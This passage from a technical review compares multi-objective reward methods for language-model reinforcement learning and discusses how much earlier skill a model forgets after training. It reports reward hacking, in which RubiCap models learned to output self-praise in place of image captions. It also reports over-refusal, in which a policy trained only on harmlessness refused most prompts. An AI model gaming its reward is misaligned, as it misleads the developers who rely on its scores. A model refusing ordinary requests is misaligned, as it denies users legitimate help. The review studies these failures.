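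On science questions, PRISM beat the best baseline by 17.8 points with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, but most of that lead came from format. On GPQA, 81% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 28% for the best baseline, while accuracy was 33.0% against 30.8%. The paper also reports a lead of 8.0 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but this depends on a GPQA average of 58.45 that does not match the listed scores. Averaging those scores as in the paper's other rows gives 47.62 and reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

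Liang and colleagues trained one policy per reward, with rewards for correctness, format and longer reasoning. After training, they varied which policy had the largest weight. Each reward's measure was highest when its own policy had the largest weight.

### What combining policies loses

Combining probabilities one word at a time doesn't account for what each policy would write next. Suppose two policies both start an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "Partly" 40% of the time. After "Yes", one always gives instructions and the other always gives a warning. After "Partly", both write the same text. Multiplying the probabilities of whole answers would always select "Partly", because no answer starting with "Yes" is possible under both policies. Combining only the first-word probabilities still gives "Yes" 60% of the time, after which the policies have no continuation in common. Real policies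 rarely give any text zero probability, but the same mistake can occur in milder forms.

Policies trained on a single reward can also become extreme. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts, and the one trained only on helpfulness became far more harmful. Neither reward favored answers that serve both aims, such as refusing the dangerous part of a request and helping with the rest. Averaging the weights of these two policies, as *Rewarded soups* does, gave worse results than training policies on both rewards together. PRISM reduces this problem by having the combined policy write the training answers.

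PRISM's policies aren't fully separate either. To save memory, they share one model and differ only in a short learned prefix. The positive policies all update the shared weights, so their gradients can still conflict there. The negative policy changes only its own prefix. Writing an answer also takes more computation, since the model processes each token once per policy, or four times with three rewards and the negative policy. Running the policies in parallel limits the delay.

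### Trade-offs that no update rule removes

Projection guarantees an improvement only for a very small step. Suppose a step of size η along PCGrad's direction (2, 3) changes safety by η − 6.5η², where the second term comes from the curvature of the objective. A step of 0.1 then raises safety by 0.035, but a step of 0.2 lowers it by 0.06.

The optimiser can also undo the projection. ORPG passes its combined gradient to AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales the update for each weight. On its first step, AdamW moves every weight by about the same amount, so (2, 3) becomes (1, 1) and the gain in safety disappears. The gradients are also estimated from one batch of prompts, so an update that protects safety on those prompts may reduce it on others. Chen and colleagues note that their proof of convergence does not cover training on batches.

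Even with exact gradients and tiny steps, some goals are incompatible. In the Reddit data, the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of pairs. Chen and colleagues measure success on each objective by

σ(log π(preferred) − log π(rejected))

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If two objectives prefer opposite answers, their scores for that pair always add up to 1, so any gain in quality is an equal loss in conciseness. RACO's improvements on both must come from the other 40% of pairs. If the test pairs conflict equally often, the two average scores can't add up to more than 1.4 under any method.

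Their worked example follows such a trade-off over 100 steps. Its two objectives, weighted 5% and 95%, conflict on every pair. Lower losses are better.

| Training | Loss, 5% objective | Loss, 95% objective | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

CAGrad's first step reduced both losses slightly, but by the end every method had made the minor objective worse. The weighted sum reached the lowest total loss under the developer's weights. Chen and colleagues also prove that RACO can converge only to points where the gradient of this same weighted loss is zero. A large model has many such points, so RACO may still reach a better one, but its goal is the same.

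### Comparisons with a tuned weighted sum

Each of these updates is a weighted sum, so a fair test compares it with the best fixed weights a developer could find. Fang and colleagues' mathematics experiment suggests that even untuned weights can perform almost as well. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens, prioritizing correctness.

| Update | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
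| None | 65.52% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 60.69% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 59.35% | 1,392 |
| Plain sum of gradients | 66.04% | 2,400 |
| Projection only | 66.15% | 2,448 |
| ORPG | 66.66% | 2,554 |

The plain sum, with equal weights, was 0.6 points less accurate than ORPG, but its answers were 6% shorter. On a combined measure of accuracy and length over three token limits, it scored 0.5236 and ORPG scored 0.5226, a difference well within the variation between runs.

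The much larger gap between the plain sum and GRPO probably has little to do with separating the gradients. All the versions with separate gradients compare lengths only among correct answers, so a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. GRPO and GDPO apparently rewarded brevity in every answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, limiting the length reward to correct answers made GDPO more accurate even without separate gradients.

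Li and colleagues trained policies with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, using either a weighted sum of rewards or a variant of GAPO that applies the weights to gradients of equal length. The weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8, and the GAPO variant did better in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6. The same weight has different effects in the two methods because rewards and gradients have different scales, so it is more informative to compare the range of trade-offs each method can reach. On that basis, Li and colleagues judge the GAPO variant somewhat better.

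RACO's results on summaries are the clearest evidence against the weighted sum, which did worse over all five weightings. But Chen and colleagues chose the constant c separately for different models, with values from 0.4 to 0.8, and the weighted sum has no equivalent setting to tune. Liang and colleagues' main results include only one weighted sum per task, so they don't show whether the weighted sum would have matched PRISM with better weights.

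Searching for good weights requires another training run for each set, so a gradient method that matched the best weights at the first attempt would be worth the extra memory. ORPG's results do not show that it reliably does so. Fang and colleagues tried five combinations of its two settings on the mathematics task, and accuracy ranged from 65.43% to 66.66%. Three of the five were less accurate than the plain sum.

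## Whether a split reward preserves earlier skills

Gradient projection can protect an objective only if training computes a gradient for it, and the other ways of splitting a reward have a similar limit. For example, a developer who rewards accuracy, format and brevity separately may also want the model to keep translating Korean and refusing dangerous requests. None of the three rewards measures those skills, so whether the model keeps them depends on the side effects of training on the other three objectives.

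### Measuring forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues measure forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on tasks that the training did not target:

drop = (1/M) Σ_j [A_before(j) − A_after(j)]

Here M is the number of untargeted tasks and A(j) is the model's accuracy on task j. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task. Suppose a model scores 60%, 45%, 80% and 70% on four untargeted tests before training, and 58%, 46%, 71% and 70% afterwards. It has lost 2, −1, 9 and 0 points, so the drop is the average, 2.5 points, even though the third skill got much worse.

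By this definition, the drop in AIME accuracy in the GDPO experiments was interference rather than forgetting, because those runs rewarded correct mathematics.

A single test's average can hide losses too. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so they compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after training. They count a question as forgotten if the model got it right before and wrong after, and they call the opposite change backward transfer. The fall in accuracy is the share of questions forgotten minus the share showing backward transfer. On a test of 100 questions, a nine-point fall could mean that the model lost nine correct answers and gained none, or that it lost 20 and gained 11.

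Some of these changes come from lucky guesses. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that seem forgotten by chance as

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a is the model's accuracy. The first factor estimates how many questions the model originally guessed right, and the second is the share it now gets wrong. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions and no wrong answer becomes right, raw forgetting is 10%. The formula attributes 2% to chance, which leaves 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, which does not match their formula.)

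The correction does not cover questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. Harmon and colleagues sample answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would get some questions right on one attempt and wrong on the next. They also point out that a wrong answer does not prove the knowledge is gone, since the model may just have stopped giving it in response to that prompt.

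### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

Chen and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time. The tasks were following explicit instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target number. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and two safety datasets. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The supervised runs in the table trained models to imitate correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All figures are percentage points, and a negative drop means the untargeted skills improved.

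| Model and target task | Supervised gain | Supervised drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In five of the six cases, the model lost more points on untargeted tasks after supervised fine-tuning than it gained on the target. GRPO caused a noticeable drop only once.

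Some of the drop in skills after supervised training probably reflects a change in how the model responds more than lost knowledge. After supervised training on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which consists of ordinary requests, fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, probably because the model had stopped writing normal replies. After GRPO training on the same puzzle, its win rate was 42.0%.

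GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in three ways that could explain the gap: it has a KL penalty, it weights answers by their advantages, and it learns from answers that the current policy generates (on-policy data). Chen and colleagues tested each difference. Removing the KL penalty left the balance of gains and drops about the same, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

Chen and colleagues tested the role of the advantages by training with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward. This test matters for split rewards because methods such as GDPO and CorrGRPO change only the advantages. Models trained with REINFORCE on MMLU or Countdown forgot almost nothing, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the advantages mainly affect how much a model learns. Their IFEval results fit this conclusion less well. The Llama model gained nearly as much with REINFORCE as with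 GRPO (17.8 points against 18.4) but forgot more than twice as much (7.7 against 3.4). How an algorithm computes advantages may therefore affect forgetting somewhat, though far less than the choice between reinforcement learning and imitation.

The remaining possible explanation is on-policy data. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting. But when Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting.

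Chen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simulation in which a curve with two humps represents the policy. One hump stands for old knowledge, and the other has to move to match a new task. Imitation trains the policy on samples from the new task, which the policy considers unlikely, and moves some probability from the old hump to cover them. Reinforcement learning uses samples from the policy itself and shifts the second hump towards the new task, leaving the first nearly intact. But when the new task was further away, the policy trained with reinforcement learning began to forget too.

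Harmon and colleagues found a smaller difference in practice when they compared almost 30 trained models with their starting checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Among models trained to reason at length, they saw similar forgetting after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, so they report the two together. Models that started from a base model (one trained only to predict text) gained a lot in mathematics and logic and forgot little overall, but forgot more about culture.

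This is a weaker test of the cause, because the models came from different developers and differed in data, size and starting point. It does show that supervised training does not always cause skill losses as large as those in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Harmon and colleagues note that widely used training procedures cause much less forgetting than earlier research on continual learning would suggest.

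### How far the policy moves

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also find in *RL's Razor* that on-policy data protects old skills. They suggest this is because forgetting depends on how far the policy moves from the original model, measured by KL divergence on the new task, and on-policy training tends to find a solution close to that model.

In one study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a KL penalty. For the language model, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, truthfulness and coding. Because settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the two. At similar accuracy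 on the new task, reinforcement learning kept much more of the old skill.

They also studied forgetting in a small image-recognition network that they could train hundreds of times. It first learned to classify clothes and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so the task had many equally good solutions. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while curves based on the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%.

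Supervised training on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that, in the small network, forgetting depended more on the solution than on the algorithm that found it.

An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% and wrong answers 60%. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in proportion, the model gives A 75% of the time and B 25%. This is the closest always-correct policy to the original, with a KL divergence of log(1/0.4), or 0.92. Imitating a teacher who always gives B would produce a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

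Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to this closest policy under certain conditions, which they acknowledge neural networks do not generally meet. The proof uses reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's answers, whereas their best predictor of forgetting averages over the original model's. The difference seems minor, since reverse KL still explained 93% of the variation in the small network.

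The relationship is looser in language models. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in Shenfeld and colleagues' own experiments, but Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52, which means a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Their results include clear exceptions. A Qwen model trained to imitate its own earlier answers to MMLU questions had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points on other tasks. A Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing.

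The tasks differ in the length and style of their answers, so their divergences may not be comparable. But the measure also fails within a single task. Chen and colleagues report six pairs of supervised runs that share a model and a task but differ in who wrote the example answers. In four of these pairs, the run with the lower divergence forgot more. GRPO had the lowest divergence and the smallest drop in every case, so the measure separates reinforcement learning from imitation better than it ranks similar runs. Any comparison of a split reward with an unsplit one would be between similar runs.

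### What the form of the reward can change

These results suggest two ways the form of a reward could affect old skills. It could change how far the policy moves, or it could include a score for the old skill. Splitting accuracy from brevity doesn't add such a score, so any benefit to a skill that neither reward checks has to come from a change in how far the policy moves.

Splitting a reward often does not change how training moves the policy. If a judge scores each criterion separately, and the scores for each answer add up to the overall score it would have received, ordinary GRPO makes exactly the same update. In theory the final policy is also the same, because under a KL penalty of strength β the ideal policy is proportional to π_0 exp(r/β), where π_0 is the starting policy and r is the total reward, however many criteria it combines.

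Stricter criteria require a larger change from the original model. In the example above, 40% of the model's original answers were correct, so a policy that is always correct must have a KL divergence of at least 0.92. If the answer must also be in a box, and only a quarter of the correct answers originally had one, the minimum rises to log(1/0.1), or 2.30. This minimum is the same whether one overall judge requires both properties or two separate checks do.

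Larger rewards also move the policy further from the original model at the same KL penalty. Suppose half of a model's answers earn a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and the KL coefficient β is 1. The ideal policy succeeds 73% of the time and has a divergence of 0.11 from the original. If the reward for success doubles, the ideal policy succeeds 88% of the time and the divergence triples to 0.33. GRPO removes the scale of the raw rewards when it normalises them, but larger advantages have a similar effect to larger rewards. If a method lets advantages grow as the developer adds rewards, as GDPO would without its final rescaling, the same KL penalty restrains the policy less. A developer who compares split and unsplit rewards at the same β may therefore be comparing policies that have moved different distances from the original model.

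Splitting the reward could help preserve earlier skills if it makes the reward harder to exploit. A policy that finds a loophole in a vague overall rating may move a long way toward strange answers, and specific checks may close that loophole. Faster learning could also help. CoCA reached the ordinary rubric reward's best medical score in about a third of the time, so a developer who stopped training there might avoid some drift. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

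### A rubric compared with an overall rating

In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images in detail, then tested them on skills that the training did not reward. For each image, five vision-language models (models that handle images and text) wrote captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared these with a caption by the model in training and wrote pass-or-fail criteria for what that caption had missed or got wrong. Each criterion had a weight of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how serious the fault was. During training, a small text-only model checked each new caption against the criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the caption met.

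Huang and colleagues emphasise that RubiCap forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. That comparison provides little evidence about the effect of splitting the reward, because reinforcement learning would probably forget less whatever form its reward took. Their tables also include a more useful comparison, with models each trained by GRPO on a single score. The score is the overlap in wording between a caption and a reference caption, an overall rating from 0 to 10 by a vision-language model, or the same kind of rating by a judge that is also given the reference caption.

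The table below shows the average drop on nine benchmarks of questions about pictures, charts and documents. PixMoCap and DenseFusion are the two sets of training images.

| Reward | 3B, PixMoCap | 3B, DenseFusion | 2B, PixMoCap | 2B, DenseFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a reference caption | 8.4 | 10.5 | 19.1 | 11.6 |
| Overall rating | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Overall rating, with a reference caption | 30.3 | 23.0 | 33.9 | 9.7 |
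| Rubric | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

All these runs used the same algorithm and training settings, but for the 3-billion-parameter model on PixMoCap, the drop ranged from 1.5 to 30.3 points depending on the reward. On-policy data therefore does not protect old skills under every reward. Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. used rewards that check for a correct answer or a successful action, which may be harder to exploit than a judge's opinion.

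The worst results came from reward hacking. On PixMoCap, both models trained with the reference-based rating learned to output praise such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete" instead of describing the image. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 20% and 18% on two tests with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. Scores below chance suggest that it was not choosing from the options. It still scored 85% on questions about documents, down from 93%, so it had kept much of its ability to read images.

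The overall rating is a fairer comparison because it did not cause this collapse. Rubric-trained models' scores fell by 3.5 to 4.8 points less than those of models trained on the overall rating in all four settings, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rubric-trained models also wrote better captions, so they did not keep their old skills merely by learning less. In the first setting, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on the overall rating lost nothing on two of the nine tests but lost 19.5 points on ScienceQA, a test of school science. The rubric-trained model lost less than one point on ScienceQA. These uneven losses could mean that the overall rating damaged particular skills, or that it changed how the model responds to certain kinds of question.

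However, the two rewards differ in more than the number of checks. The rubric contains information from five other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the overall rating relies on what one 7-billion-parameter judge can detect. The two rewards also use different judge models. The rubric targets the faults of the model being trained, which may change less of its existing behaviour. Huang and colleagues do not report how far each policy moved, and their training objective had no KL penalty to limit this.

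Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that splitting the reward is not alone the main cause, at least for caption quality. They replaced the image-specific rubric with four general criteria, such as clarity and conciseness, and had the vision-language judge score each one separately. Judges preferred the resulting 3-billion-parameter model's captions to the untrained model's 55.6% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the model trained on the same vision-language judge's overall rating and 67.6% for the one trained on the image-specific rubric. Separate scores on general criteria did worse than a single score, but the overall rating asked about accuracy and completeness, so the two rewards also differed in what they measured. Huang and colleagues do not report scores on the nine benchmarks for the model trained on general criteria.

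To isolate the effect of splitting the reward, a developer would need to use the same criteria, judge and training prompts in every run and change only whether the scores stay separate. The developer would also need to compare the runs at equal KL divergence or equal performance on the target task. Otherwise, one reward might appear to preserve more earlier skills only because the model learned less from it. RubiCap's comparison does not meet these conditions.

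The DRACO experiments come closer to holding criteria and judging constant, because they compared training with and without credit for individual steps while using the same type of rubric. On τ-bench, which was not used in training, step credit slightly lowered the score with the fixed rubric and slightly raised it with the new ones. But every trained model beat the untrained one, so the test showed no forgetting that step credit could have prevented and instead measured how well new skills carried over.

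### Skills that training still rewards

A model can also keep a skill because training continues to reward it. Bai and colleagues report that LongCat-Flash remained broadly competitive in reasoning and coding after training with RDPO, which whitens the rewards. Mathematics and coding were two of the four tasks in the training mixture, and each had its own correctness reward alongside a reward for length. The scores are therefore evidence of how well RDPO handles competing objectives, but not of whether it preserves skills that no reward covers.

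The smaller Meituan model got worse at creative writing under RDPO, even though writing was in the training mixture and had three rewards of its own. Including a skill in the mixture creates an incentive to preserve it, but other rewards can outweigh that incentive, or the skill's own rewards may measure it badly.

Large developers often train several skills in one stage, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter Korean and English model whose multi-stage reinforcement learning jointly trained instruction following, human preferences, tool use and safety under a shared reward framework. Mixing skills keeps more of them rewarded during training, whether or not the algorithm later separates those rewards. For example, adding safety prompts to a mathematics run and scoring them with one overall rating would protect safety more directly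 than dividing the mathematics reward into ten parts.

### Making retention a criterion

A developer who knows which skills to protect can score them directly. The simplest method is to add prompts the model could answer before training and give a reward of 1 for each answer that is still correct. Training then includes the comparison that Harmon and colleagues use to measure forgetting.

Under GRPO, an old question has no effect on the update while the model answers it correctly in every sample, because all the advantages are zero. If one of eight samples is wrong, the wrong answer receives an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one receives +0.38, so the reward strongly discourages wrong answers when the skill begins to decline. If every sample is wrong, the advantages are zero again, and the reward can no longer restore the skill.

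However, the reward can miss early damage. If the model is still right 99% of the time, a group of eight samples has only about an 8% chance of containing a mistake. The developer can use more samples, but each one raises the cost of training.

These questions are separate prompts, so a good score on a new task cannot offset a lost skill within the same answer, as it can when a formula adds two criteria. The new task and the old skill can still conflict in the model's weights. Gradient projection could prioritize the old skill, since the added prompts supply a gradient for it. Shenfeld and colleagues computed such a gradient for their small network and found that the updates that moved the policy furthest also tended to be more closely aligned with the direction that increases forgetting.

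The KL penalty protects old skills less selectively. It discourages every change in the answers to the training prompts, whether the change harms an old skill, improves the new one or does neither. But it doesn't require a list of skills, which is an advantage because nobody can list every skill a language model has. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the penalty was mostly unnecessary, but their rewards were easy to verify. The RubiCap models that forgot the most had no penalty, and a penalty might have kept them from drifting as far toward self-praise.

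OpenAI used a third method in 2022 to train InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. The company had found that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered scores on some standard language tests, a loss that it called an alignment tax. It therefore mixed the model's original kind of training text into the reinforcement learning, so that the objective became

E[r] − β KL + γ E[log π(text)]

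The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. OpenAI reported that adding this term worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. The text covers far more subjects than a list of test questions could, but predicting it well does not guarantee that the model will still answer questions or refuse requests as the developer wants.

A developer can directly reward a model for retaining earlier skills, but that reward covers only the skills and prompts the developer chose. The model might keep answering the selected questions while forgetting related ones. Scores on rewarded questions also no longer measure forgetting, so the developer has to test the model on questions and skills that no reward has covered.
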